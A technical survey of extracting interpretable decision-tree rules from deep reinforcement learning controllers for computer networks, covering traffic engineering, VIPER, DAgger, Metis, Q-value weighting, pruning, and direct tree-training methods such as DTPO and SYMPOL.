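# Interpretable rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controllers for computer networks

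## Learned network controllers and why operators want rules

A computer network consists of switches and routers connected by links, and each link has a capacity, the most traffic it can carry per second. Routing means choosing the path that data takes from its source to its destination. Traffic engineering means choosing paths, and the share of traffic each one carries, to keep links from becoming congested. It starts from the traffic matrix, a table of demands, where each demand is the volume of traffic that one source has to send to one destination. Engineers judge a choice by link utilisation, the traffic on a link divided by the link's capacity. They usually care most about the maximum link utilisation, the highest value in the network, because queues build up first at the busiest link.

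In a traditional network, each router computes its own routes. In a software-defined network (SDN), a central program called the controller collects measurements from all the switches, uses them to compute routes for the whole network, and installs those routes in the switches as forwarding entries.

In a simple network, two paths connect sites A and B. The northern path can carry 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), the southern path can carry 5, and A has 9 Gbps to send to B. An even split puts 4.5 Gbps on each path, so the northern path runs at 45% of capacity and the southern path at 90%. Sending everything north also loads the busier path to 90%. Sending two thirds north and one third south loads both paths to 60%, and no other split gives a lower maximum. The fractions of traffic sent along each path are called split ratios.

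A single demand can be routed with simple arithmetic, but a network of *N* sites has *N*(*N* − 1) demands, each with several candidate paths. These paths share links, so moving traffic off one link adds load to another. Conventional systems solve the problem with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geminet* that researchers have looked for alternatives because the solvers struggle to keep up with changes in traffic as networks grow, while a trained neural network produces its answer much faster.

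### Reinforcement learning on two paths

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the controller observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. In the two-path network, suppose each step lasts five minutes. The state is the current demand and the current split. The action is the next split: even, two to one in favour of the north, or everything north. The reward is minus the maximum link utilisation, with a further 1 subtracted whenever the split changes. The penalty for changing the split is included because rerouting can deliver packets out of order, which leads senders to slow down, as Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020) point out in *CFR-RL*.

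A policy is the function that maps each state to an action. Training looks for the policy with the largest total reward over time, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Two quantities describe how good a policy π is. The value function *V* gives the total future reward expected from a state if the controller follows π. The Q-value gives the same total for taking a particular action first and following π afterwards:

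$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma V^{\pi}(s_1)\,\big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\big]$$

Suppose the split is even, demand stays at 9 Gbps, γ is 0.9, and the controller acts optimally after its first move. The three actions then compare as follows.

| Next split | Reward now | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Even (no change) | −0.9 | −7.2 |
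| Two to one | −1.6 | −7.0 |
| Everything north | −1.9 | −8.2 |

Leaving things as they are gives the highest immediate reward, but the Q-values favour the two-to-one split because its penalty applies once and its benefit recurs at every later step. The Q-values also measure how much a mistake matters. Delaying by a step lowers the expected return by 0.2, while sending everything north lowers it by 1.2. Methods that turn a neural network into rules use this difference.

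Nobody can tabulate Q-values for every possible traffic matrix, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy. Zhang and colleagues' CFR-RL is a routing controller of this kind. Its state is the traffic matrix, its action is a small set of flows to reroute, and its reward is 1/*U*, where *U* is the maximum link utilisation after a linear programme has worked out the best split ratios for the chosen flows. Choosing the flows is the hard part, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 flows out of 100. Training adjusts the network's weights θ by the rule

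$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta)\,\big(r_t-b(s_t)\big)$$

where *b* is the average reward seen so far in that state and α sets the size of the adjustment. A choice that earned more than average becomes more probable, and one that earned less becomes rarer. Zhang and colleagues report near-optimal performance from rerouting only 10% to 21.3% of total traffic.

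Training produces θ, a long list of numbers, and no entry in it corresponds to a rule such as "send two thirds north when demand is high".

A decision tree would contain such an entry. It is a flow chart in which each branching point tests the state and each end point, or leaf, gives an action. If the state of the two-path network also includes whether the southern path is working, the tree can test that first. If the path is not working, the leaf is "everything north". If it is, a second test checks whether demand exceeds 3 Gbps, the point where the benefit of a better split outweighs the downside of making the change, provided demand holds steady. Above 3 Gbps the leaf is "two to one", and otherwise it is "keep the present split". Any route from the top to a leaf reads as an if-then rule, such as "if the southern path works and demand exceeds 3 Gbps, then send two thirds north and one third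 south". An engineer can check this rule, dispute it or change the threshold to 4 Gbps.

### The controllers that recur

Most of the work on extracting rules uses the same few controllers, and only one of them does routing across a whole network.

Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained it to pick the bitrate of each few-second chunk based on recent download speeds and the amount of video in the player's buffer. Pensieve improved average viewing quality by 12% to 25% over the best existing scheme.

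*AuTO* (Chen, Lingys and colleagues, 2018) schedules flows, the individual transfers between servers in a data centre. One learned agent sets the thresholds that servers use to sort short flows into priority queues, and a second sets the priority, rate limit and path of each long flow.

Aurora controls congestion by setting how fast a sender transmits. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) defined its state as a short history of delay and loss statistics and its reward as 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss.

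RouteNet predicts the delay and jitter on every path of a network from the topology, the routing and the traffic matrix. In *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for network modeling and optimization*, Rusek, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2019) used these predictions in an optimiser that compares candidate routings. Later work on interpretation examines the resulting closed-loop routing controller.

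Rusek and colleagues trained RouteNet by supervised learning, on examples with known answers from a simulator that tracks every packet, rather than by reinforcement learning. DOTE and FIGRET do not use reinforcement learning either. *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) separates them from traffic engineering systems that do, and describes them as learning a direct mapping from past demands to split ratios. This matters for rule extraction because a method that needs Q-values can get them from the training of Pensieve but not from a supervised predictor.

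### Local and global controllers

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sorts learned controllers into two classes. Local controllers use data from one place and act there, such as at a switch or in a video player, while global controllers use data from the whole network and decide for many flows at once. The paper's framework, Metis, treats Pensieve, AuTO and Aurora as local and the RouteNet loop as global, and uses a different technique for each class.

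Rules extracted from local controllers are written as decision trees. People already write hand-made local controllers as rules ("serve the shortest job first", "lower the bitrate when the buffer runs low"), so a tree has the form that engineers expect. A tree may also stay small, because a sensible local policy takes the same action over large regions of its state space. For example, any good video controller picks a low bitrate when bandwidth and buffer are both low, whatever the exact figures.

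A global controller outputs a set of paths of varying length through a graph, and its input is just as unwieldy. A network of 22 sites, which is small by current standards, has 462 demands, and one of 1,739 sites, the largest that Liu and colleagues use, has about three million. A tree tests one number at a time, so a tree over three million numbers would not help anyone understand the controller. For the RouteNet loop, Meng and colleagues therefore leave the controller as it is and search for the combinations of path and link that matter most to its output. An operator learns which paths and links to examine, but does not get a replacement controller.

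The boundary between the classes is not sharp. AuTO's two neural networks run in a central system that pools information from every server, and only the sorting of short flows happens locally. Liu and colleagues describe RedTE, a traffic engineering system that is trained centrally but lets each node set its own split ratios from local observations. Which technique will work depends on the form of the controller's input and output. A tree suits a short list of numbers and a few possible actions, wherever the controller runs. Trees could therefore be used for routing in principle, but results from a video player do not establish how well they would perform there.

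### What goes wrong with an unreadable controller

*Demystifying Deep Learning in Networking* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a position paper, was the first to present the problem to network researchers. Its case study was DeepRM, a reinforcement learner that decides which waiting job a computing cluster should run next. DeepRM schedules jobs rather than traffic, but the difficulties apply to learned controllers generally.

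A plausible account of a neural network's behaviour can be wrong without anyone noticing. Zheng and colleagues give an example in the slides for their paper. A scheduler offered jobs of length 5, 1, 3 and 10 picks the job of length 1, and when offered 9, 2, 7 and 15, it picks the job of length 2. An observer concludes that it runs the shortest job first, but when offered 20, 11, 13 and 14, it picks none of them and waits.

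Trust is another reason operators want rules. On workloads like those in its training, DeepRM beat a rule-based scheduler in all four comparisons on the slides, with an average slowdown (a job's total time in the system divided by its running time) of 3.0 to 3.9 against 4.5 to 5.4. On workloads with a different distribution, it lost all four, at 10.6 to 12.0 against 9.7 to 10.8. The rule-based scheduler also did far worse on these workloads, so a readable rule can still perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, but an engineer can work out beforehand where that will happen.

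The remaining difficulty is incorporating what engineers already know. Large systems often keep resource utilisation below a limit, 80% in the paper's example, to leave room for a burst of traffic or a failed component. Zheng and colleagues apply the limit to a cluster's processors and memory, but it makes equal sense for network links. Engineers can add the limit to a hand-written scheduler with one line of code, but they can't do the same in a neural network. Training may not teach the network the limit either, because the events that justify it are rare. A burst that reduces reward by 10 units but occurs once in 10,000 steps lowers the average by 0.001 units per step, so it has little effect on training that optimises average reward.

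Such a rule is "hard to imbue", in the slides' words, but not impossible. Zheng and colleagues themselves suggest penalising the neural network during training when it departs from a trusted rule. Engineers can also correct the controller's output. For example, *Teal* (2022), a learned system for traffic engineering in wide-area networks, passes its allocations through a conventional optimisation step that reduces link overloads. Neither method lets an operator read the controller and confirm that it respects the limit.

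Zheng and colleagues tried to explain the neural network's decisions by examining individual neurons, with some success. One neuron in DeepRM responded to a job's length only between 5 and 15 time units, much like a threshold test in a decision tree. Two years later, Meng and colleagues took a different approach, arguing that operators have little use for the activity of neurons and want to know which inputs lead to which decisions. They also objected that neural controllers are hard to debug, heavy to run and hard to adjust in daily operation.

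One complaint about debugging learned controllers is that when performance drops, nobody can identify the faulty component or, once they suspect one, say how to redesign the neural network. Larger neural networks make this worse, but even small ones are unreadable. Aurora has only two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, yet operators cannot read a rule from its weights.

The overhead of these systems is easier to measure. Meng and colleagues found that loading a neural bitrate controller in a mobile browser added around 10 seconds to page load time. Chen and colleagues measured delays above 60 milliseconds for a scheduler with a single hidden layer, in every software framework they tried. A 1 Gbps link can carry 7.5 megabytes in 60 milliseconds, which is more than the size of 99.99% of the flows in a web search workload, so nearly all of those flows would finish before the scheduler made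 a decision about them. For this reason, AuTO does not use its neural networks to make decisions about individual short flows.

This complaint does not apply well to traffic engineering, where the alternative is a slow solver rather than a quick rule. On a network of more than 1,700 nodes, with traffic from Microsoft's wide-area network, *Teal* ran several orders of magnitude faster than the production optimisation engine. Memory is the bigger problem there. Liu and colleagues found that training HARP, a leading learned system that handles topology changes, needed more than 80 gibibytes of memory on a 754-node network.

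In routing, the biggest problem with an opaque learned controller is that its decisions are hard to adjust. An operator may need to move one flow off a link for an afternoon, such as during maintenance. Without knowing why the controller put the flow there, the operator cannot tell which other path has room for it or what else the move will disrupt.

### How far learned traffic engineering has got

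Published results for learned traffic engineering are strong and come mostly from recorded traffic. *Learning to Flow (Between Datacenters)* (2026) reports that models trained directly on past traffic clearly outperform the state of the art, including methods that first predict demand and then optimise for it. However, Liu and colleagues, writing for a leading networking conference in May 2026, state that existing schemes "remain impractical" for production. Operational networks can go through tens of distinct topologies within a few weeks. Most learned systems need retraining after a change, and the rest need too much memory. *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks* adds that simple reinforcement learners have trouble incorporating link capacities and may frequently exceed them in practice.

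Liu and colleagues do not list opacity as an obstacle. Researchers who build interpretation tools claim that operators hesitate to deploy the controllers because they cannot read them, but neither Zheng and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues support this with a survey of operators. The claim is reasonable, since somebody has to answer for an outage, but if a controller breaks whenever the topology changes, a readable version of it would too.

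Meanwhile, the controllers are getting larger. *NetRL* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the policy for video bitrate, load balancing and congestion control, and reports better results than earlier learned systems on each. The paper counts Pensieve and Aurora as the classics of the field, and names speed and interpretability as the strengths of the older hand-written rules.

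## Turning a learned policy into a decision tree

Training a decision tree to copy a neural policy is called distillation, with the neural network as the teacher and the tree as the student. The usual method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted trees because a computer can prove properties of a tree far faster than those of a neural network, and they tested VIPER on games and balancing tasks. In Metis, Meng and colleagues adapted VIPER to controllers for computer networks and added a pruning step.

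Programs that learn trees from examples have existed since the 1980s. They take a table of states and the correct action for each, and return a tree that reproduces the table as closely as the tree's size allows. VIPER is mostly a method for deciding what goes into the table.

### Recording the teacher's decisions

The procedure starts by running the teacher, normally in a simulator, and recording every state it reaches and the action it takes there. Meng and colleagues record only the states that the teacher's own decisions lead to, because covering every possible state would take too much computation and most of those states would never arise in practice.

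Fitting a tree to this table and stopping there is known as behaviour cloning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why it often fails. Suppose a teacher sends flows over two paths, A and B, and never lets A fill up. The table then has no rows in which A is full. If the tree makes one bad choice and A fills, it has no examples to guide its next choice, so it will probably choose badly again.

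Let ε be the student's error rate on states from the teacher's own runs, and *T* the number of steps in a run. If one mistake did not lead to others, the student would make about *T*ε mistakes per run. Ross and colleagues show that the number can grow as fast as *T*²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the student averages one mistake per run if mistakes stay isolated, and about 37 if it never recovers from its first.

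### Labelling the states that the student reaches

The remedy of Ross and colleagues is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. After fitting a first tree to the teacher's runs, the program puts the tree in control and records the states that follow. It then asks the teacher what it would have done in each of those states, adds the answers to the table, and fits a new tree to everything collected so far:

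$$\mathcal{D}\leftarrow\mathcal{D}\cup\{(s,\pi^*(s)) : s \text{ visited by } \hat\pi_{i-1}\},\qquad \hat\pi_i=\text{tree fitted to }\mathcal{D}$$

Here π* is the teacher and π̂ᵢ is the student after round *i*. The rounds continue until the table covers the situations the student reaches, and the program keeps the best tree from any round. In one of the original experiments, a person steering a car in a video game had to supply all the labels, whereas a neural network can label any number of states with very little computation. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games to copy a player of the Atari game Pong.

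In Metis, when the tree strays from the teacher network's trajectory, the network takes over and the program records how the network recovers. Meng and colleagues repeat this until the tree follows the teacher closely.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can reduce the total reward if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The student's total loss is at most about *uT*ε. If the teacher can repair any mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the loss grows at most in proportion to *T*. If one mistake can forfeit all later reward, *u* also grows with *T*, and the guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

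DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning also shows up in practice. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled neural policies into roughly 40,000 simpler ones, including trees and linear formulas. DAgger did clearly better on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

How much this matters for routing depends on the controller's state. A video player's buffer depends on its earlier choices, so mistakes compound. CFR-RL, the routing controller that picks flows to reroute, takes only the traffic matrix as its state. In a simulation that replays recorded traffic, the next matrix is the same whatever the controller does, so a mistake hurts performance only at that step and cannot lead the student into unfamiliar states. Behaviour cloning should be adequate there. It becomes risky if the state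 includes queue lengths or the current traffic split, or if senders slow down in response to congestion.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of a car driving near a cliff, where a small steering error matters far more than on an open road. VIPER uses the teacher's Q-values to distinguish serious errors from minor ones.

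The true cost of the student's choice in state *s* is the reward lost by taking that action once and then returning control to the teacher:

$$\ell(s,\pi)=V^{\pi^*}(s)-Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi(s))$$

This quantity is zero when the student agrees with the teacher. Bastani and colleagues prove that its average over the states the student visits, multiplied by *T*, equals the total reward the student loses relative to the teacher. Minimising that average would therefore be ideal.

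Unfortunately the cost depends on which action the student takes, and nobody knows that until the tree exists. Standard tree-learning programs also only count right and wrong answers. VIPER gets around both problems by assuming that any wrong action is the worst one available. Since *Q*(*s*, *a*) is never below its own minimum over the actions,

$$\ell(s,\pi)\;\le\; w(s)\cdot\mathbb{1}[\pi(s)\neq\pi^*(s)],\qquad w(s)=V^{\pi^*}(s)-\min_{a}Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

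The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the student disagrees with the teacher and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*(*s*) depends only on the state, so the program can compute it before fitting the student. In the resampling step, the program draws a new table from the old one, choosing each row with probability proportional to its weight. The unweighted error count on the new table is, on average, proportional to the weighted error on the old one. Metis uses the same formula for this step.

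The bound is exact when there are only two actions, but it can be too high when there are more. In the earlier example with three possible splits, the weight is 1.2, which is the loss from sending everything north. A tree that keeps the even split incurs the same penalty, even though that mistake loses only 0.2.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing the student with the fewest errors, unweighted, selects the wrong one. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off at a particular spot to collect a large reward. One student always walks left, so it disagrees with the teacher only at the turning but earns nothing. Another always walks right and disagrees almost everywhere, but collects a reward nearly as large as the teacher's at the other end.

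### Teachers without Q-values

Some reinforcement learners estimate Q-values during training, and VIPER can use these directly. Others learn only a policy, which gives each action a probability. For them Bastani and colleagues set

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi^*(s,a)$$

where π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the teacher takes action *a* in state *s*. If *V* is the value of the teacher's preferred action, the weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. A state in which the teacher gives its favourite action 98% and its least favourite 1% gets a weight of 4.6. If the figures are 40% and 30%, the weight is 0.3.

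The substitution comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its Q-value. Ordinary policy-gradient training does not maintain this relation and can push the probability of a slightly better action close to 1. The weight then reflects the teacher's confidence rather than how much the choice of action matters. Kohler and colleagues don't use the substitution and treat teachers trained with PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, as unsuitable for Q-value weighting.

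If training has produced a value function and a simulator is available, the program can compute *Q* more directly from its definition, by trying each action for one step and adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. For CFR-RL on recorded traffic, the action does not affect later states, so the difference in Q-values is just the difference in immediate reward.

The harder problem in routing is computing the minimum over actions. Pensieve has 6 actions and AuTO's agent for long flows has 108, but CFR-RL has trillions. A program cannot check that many, so it would have to approximate the minimum.

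### How the weights change a tree

In the controller that sends each flow over path A or path B, a long flow has a Q-value of −1.0 on A and −1.1 on B when both paths are idle, so the teacher chooses A and the weight is 0.1. When A is nearly full, the values are −9 and −2, so the teacher chooses B and the weight is 7. A mistake in the second situation therefore counts 70 times as much as one in the first.

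Suppose the teacher slightly prefers B for short flows when both paths are idle, so the tree has something else to test. A table of 1,000 recorded decisions might look like this.

| Situation | Rows | Teacher's choice | Q for A | Q for B | Weight | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both idle, long flow | 700 | A | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 29% |
| Both idle, short flow | 280 | B | −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 12% |
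| A nearly full, long flow | 20 | B | −9 | −2 | 7 | 59% |

VIPER and Metis fit the tree with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. CART tries every threshold on every input and keeps the test that divides the rows into the most uniform groups. It then repeats the search inside each group. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is and the one used here, is 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of rows with action *k*. A group whose rows all have the same action scores 0, and an even mixture of two actions scores 0.5. To score a test, CART averages the scores of the two groups, weighted by their size.

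| First test | Impurity, original table | Impurity, resampled table |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flow long? | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Is A nearly full? | 0.40 | 0.17 |

On the original table CART tests the length of the flow first. On the resampled one it tests whether A is nearly full.

If the tree has room for only one test, the original table gives the rule "long flows to A, short flows to B". This rule matches the teacher in 98% of the rows, but each of its 20 mistakes reduces the reward by 7, for a total loss of 140. The resampled table gives "if A is nearly full use B, otherwise use A". This rule matches the teacher in only 72% of the rows, but each of its 280 mistakes reduces the reward by 0.1, for a total loss of 28, a fifth as much.

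### Pruning

With enough leaves, a tree built from either table makes no mistakes, and the order of the tests hardly matters. Real trees need far more leaves. Metis's tree for Pensieve grows to about 1,000 leaves before pruning, which is too many to read, and Meng and colleagues cut it to 200.

They use cost-complexity pruning, which accompanied CART in 1984. It scores a tree *T* by its error plus a charge for every leaf:

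$$R_\alpha(T)=R(T)+\alpha\,|T|$$

*R*(*T*) is the error on the training table, |*T*| is the number of leaves, and α is the price of a leaf. For each internal node *t*, the program works out how much the error would rise, per leaf saved, if the whole branch below it became a single leaf:

$$g(t)=\frac{R(t)-R(T_t)}{|T_t|-1}$$

*T*ₜ is the branch that starts at *t*, and *R*(*t*) is the error if *t* becomes a leaf. The program removes the branch with the smallest *g*, recalculates, and repeats. This yields a series of ever smaller trees, and an operator picks one by setting α or the number of leaves.

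In the two-path example, the full tree from the resampled table has three leaves. It tests A's load and, if A is not nearly full, the flow's length. Removing the length test raises the error by 0.118 and saves one leaf. Removing both tests raises it by 0.294 and saves two leaves, or 0.147 per leaf saved. Pruning therefore removes the length test first and keeps the more important load test.

The full tree built from the original table, without resampling, also has three leaves, but it tests length first and A's load second. The load test prevents only 20 errors in 1,000 rows, so its *g* is 0.02 and pruning would remove it first, even though it is the only test that keeps long flows off a nearly full path.

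Meng and colleagues report that the conversion takes less than 40 seconds for Pensieve and AuTO, whereas training the neural networks takes at least 4 hours for Pensieve and 8 hours for AuTO. The state must contain the relevant information, because a tree can test only the numbers it receives. Meng and colleagues therefore do not expect a tree to faithfully copy a recurrent network, which carries a hidden memory from one step to the next.

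### What resampling gains in practice

Meng and colleagues tested resampling on video streaming by comparing Pensieve trees built with and without it. Resampling improved viewing quality on 73% of the network traces, with a median gain of 1.5% over all traces. They describe the step as a final improvement that operators may skip if performance is not critical.

The effect in Pong was much larger, though Bastani and colleagues measured it by tree size rather than performance. To play a perfect game, a tree needed 769 nodes with the weights and 7,967 without them. To score 20 out of 21, it needed 127 with them and 3,459 without. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but finds that they still do not perform as well as possible for their size.

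Kohler and colleagues found that weighting by Q-values did best on Atari games, while plain DAgger did best on simulated robots. Pong and Pensieve plausibly differ because a missed ball loses the point, whereas a poor bitrate usually makes only a few seconds of video slightly worse. Traffic engineering probably involves many nearly equivalent choices and a few that overload a link, but none of these experiments tested it.

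Traffic engineering may also need several trees. In a system such as RedTE, where each node sets its own split ratios, how much one node's mistake hurts performance depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents by training their trees jointly, which requires a lot of computation. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) instead weights each state by the difference in value between the team's best and worst joint actions, then trains each agent's tree separately. Training therefore emphasizes the same critical states for every tree. For routers that share links, one such state might be when two nodes could together overload a link.

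### What the performance bound guarantees

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for Q-DAgger, the general form of their method. Write *J*(π) for minus the total reward of policy π, so that lower is better. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the students from the *N* rounds satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\varepsilon_N+\tilde{O}(1)$$

Here ε_N is the average weighted loss of the best student in the permitted class, measured on the states that came up during the *N* rounds. The last term stays roughly constant as *T* grows. The middle term of the corresponding DAgger bound is *uT*ε_N, where ε_N is unweighted. The weights inside the new ε_N can be as large as *u*, so that factor has not disappeared. But if the student is accurate in the critical states, the new bound grows in proportion to *T* even when the student makes mistakes elsewhere, whereas DAgger's bound grows with *T*² in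 such tasks however well the student does in the critical states.

The proof assumes a convex loss and a learning algorithm with guarantees for that loss. Decision trees do not have a convex loss, and VIPER replaces the algorithm with CART. Bastani and colleagues describe the result as a heuristic. The theorem therefore does not cover the trees that VIPER and Metis produce.

Other conditions are also hard to meet. The weights must come from the teacher's true Q-values, but in practice these Q-values are estimated. The number of rounds must be of the order of ℓ²*T*² log(1/δ), where ℓ is the largest possible weighted loss. With a largest loss of 7 and 100 steps, ℓ²*T*² is 490,000, compared with the 80 rounds used for Pong. ε_N is small only if some tree of the permitted size copies the teacher well. If the teacher's policy needs 500 leaves and the limit is 16, the bound still holds but is very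 loose.

### Trees that output numbers

Choosing a bitrate or a path is a classification problem. A split ratio or a queue threshold is a real number, and for these Meng and colleagues use a regression tree, in which each leaf holds the average of the teacher's outputs for the rows that reach it. CART then chooses the test that minimises the squared error in the two groups:

$$\sum_{i\in \text{left}}(y_i-\bar y_{\text{left}})^2+\sum_{i\in \text{right}}(y_i-\bar y_{\text{right}})^2$$

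Suppose a teacher sends 50%, 52%, 66% and 68% of traffic north when demand is 2, 3, 8 and 9 Gbps. Splitting the data between 3 and 8 Gbps gives two leaves with averages of 51% and 67% and a total squared error of 0.0004. Splitting between 2 and 3 Gbps gives an error of 0.0152, so CART chooses the split between 3 and 8. A leaf can also hold several numbers, such as the shares for four paths. If each of the teacher's outputs adds up to 100%, so does their average, so the leaf still gives a valid traffic split.

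The drawback is that the output changes in steps. In the example, it jumps from 51% to 67% when demand crosses the threshold, and approximating a smooth policy more closely takes many leaves. Bastani and colleagues needed a regression tree of 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot, and it scored 4,014 against the neural network's 4,189. For balancing a pole, they instead put a linear formula in each leaf, and a three-node tree achieved a perfect score.

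Resampling is also harder with real-valued outputs, since the program can't list every possible action to find the one with the lowest Q-value.

### Training a tree directly

Meng and colleagues considered training the tree directly instead of distilling it from a larger model, but argued that it would be unlikely to perform as well. They offered two hypotheses for why. The first is that tree-learning algorithms are not designed for the continual small adjustments that reinforcement learning makes, and those that can adjust a tree need a great deal of data. The second draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large neural network trains well because it contains many small candidate networks, one of which happens to have a lucky starting point. A small model trained from the start is only one candidate, so it is less likely to have such a starting point.

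Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with fitted Q iteration, which refits a tree policy at every step of training. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 200, fitted Q iteration reached 104.3 after 200,000 practice runs, while VIPER achieved a perfect score.

The evidence has since changed. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DTPO, which trains a whole tree by policy gradients. It begins with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each of 1,500 rounds it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. It then works out what the probabilities should have been:

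$$Y_t=\sigma\big(\log\pi(s_t)+\eta\,\nabla L\big)$$

*L* is an objective that rises as the policy favours actions that did better than expected, η sets the size of the adjustment, and σ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. DTPO fits a new regression tree to these targets and keeps it only if *L* improves. At the end, it turns each leaf's probabilities into a single action.

In the two-path example, the first tree would choose A and B equally often. After one round, the target for B might rise to 60% in states where A is nearly full and fall to 48% where both paths are idle. A test on A's load fits those targets best, so the next tree includes that test. DTPO never has to compute how the output changes when a threshold moves, which is impossible for a tree because its output jumps abruptly.

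Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 small tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER had the higher average score on 10 tasks and DTPO on 7. The quality of VIPER's teacher, a deep Q-network, explains much of this pattern. When the Q-network failed to learn, VIPER had no useful policy to copy. On one navigation task, VIPER and the Q-network both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3 and a neural network trained with PPO scored 53.2. On a large maze with slippery floors, the Q-network did well, and VIPER scored 0.62 against DTPO's 0.15. The results might have been different if VIPER had copied whichever neural network was better.

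In the tasks closest to networking, an administrator reboots crashed computers before the failures spread to their neighbours. VIPER performed better on two of the three layouts, and DTPO on the third.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) instead write the tree as a formula whose thresholds and choice of inputs are adjustable parameters. Every test gives a strict yes or no when the tree acts, but their method, SYMPOL, treats each test as a smooth curve when calculating adjustments, so that gradients exist. As *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) emphasises, the model is an ordinary tree throughout training, so no performance is lost in a final conversion. Marton and colleagues report trees averaging about 50 nodes. They also confirm part of Metis's argument, finding that training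 is unstable because changing a test near the top of the tree sends many states down different branches. They compensate by collecting more data per update as training proceeds.

Direct training has another advantage, which Meng and colleagues do not discuss. *SPOT* (2025) points out that a small tree will imitate the best policy poorly if that policy is too complex for it. A direct method can look for a different policy that suits the tree. For example, if the teacher's routing policy is complicated and the tree has only two leaves, the best choice might be a cautious split that the teacher never uses.

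The claim that trees cannot be trained directly is therefore wrong as a general rule. Meng and colleagues themselves cite NeuroCuts, which uses deep reinforcement learning to build a decision tree for classifying packets. Whether direct training works for larger controllers remains open, since Vos and Verwer's tasks have at most 27 inputs, while AuTO's two agents have 143 and 700. DTPO also builds a new tree in every round, so each batch must contain enough data to learn the whole policy again, and the method can get stuck on a mediocre policy. Both DTPO and SYMPOL train a neural network alongside the tree to estimate values, although the finished controller does not use it. An operator who already has a trained controller has a simpler reason to prefer distillation, which is that it takes less than a minute.

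### Pruning by reward and adding detail where value is low

Two papers from 2026 still train the student tree from a teacher policy but choose its size differently. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with a distilled tree of up to 1,024 leaves and remove the nodes the policy visits least. After each cut, they rerun the policy and keep the cut only if the reward has dropped by no more than a set amount since the previous step and remains above a fixed minimum. If a batch of cuts fails, they split it in half and test each half separately.

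Cost-complexity pruning uses errors on the training table to estimate which branches matter, without running the policy, so the estimates are only as good as the weights. Ringer and Tokic instead run the tree and measure its reward. On most of their control tasks, this worked better than limiting the tree's depth or merging nodes that were already nearly uniform, but the runs take a lot of computation and the results are noisy. On a simulated moon landing, the tree scored 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126 and 206.4 with 32, with standard deviations of about 90 to 150.

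Ringer and Tokic note that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward. In the two-path example, only 2% of decisions reach the leaf for a nearly full path, so it would be among the first candidates for removal. The reward check would keep this leaf, provided that path A fills up during the test runs. A link failure that occurs once a year would not appear in those runs, and pruning could remove the rule that handles it.

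*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) describes a method that starts with one simple rule and adds more where necessary. Each rule is a linear formula that applies to the states closer to its central point than to any other rule's. After fitting the formulas to the teacher's decisions, the method uses the teacher's Q-function to score the actions they produce. It then places new central points among the states with the lowest scores, fits the formulas again, and repeats the process.

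Choosing the points this way required far fewer formulas than choosing them at random. On the moon-landing task, it took 56 formulas on average and reached a return of 154.8, while random placement took 152 and reached 160.8. The teacher's return was 161.8. On a harder walking task, 117 formulas reached a return of 226.0, compared with 195.1 for 364 randomly placed formulas and 313.0 for the teacher. The method handles real-valued actions, so it could in principle produce split ratios.

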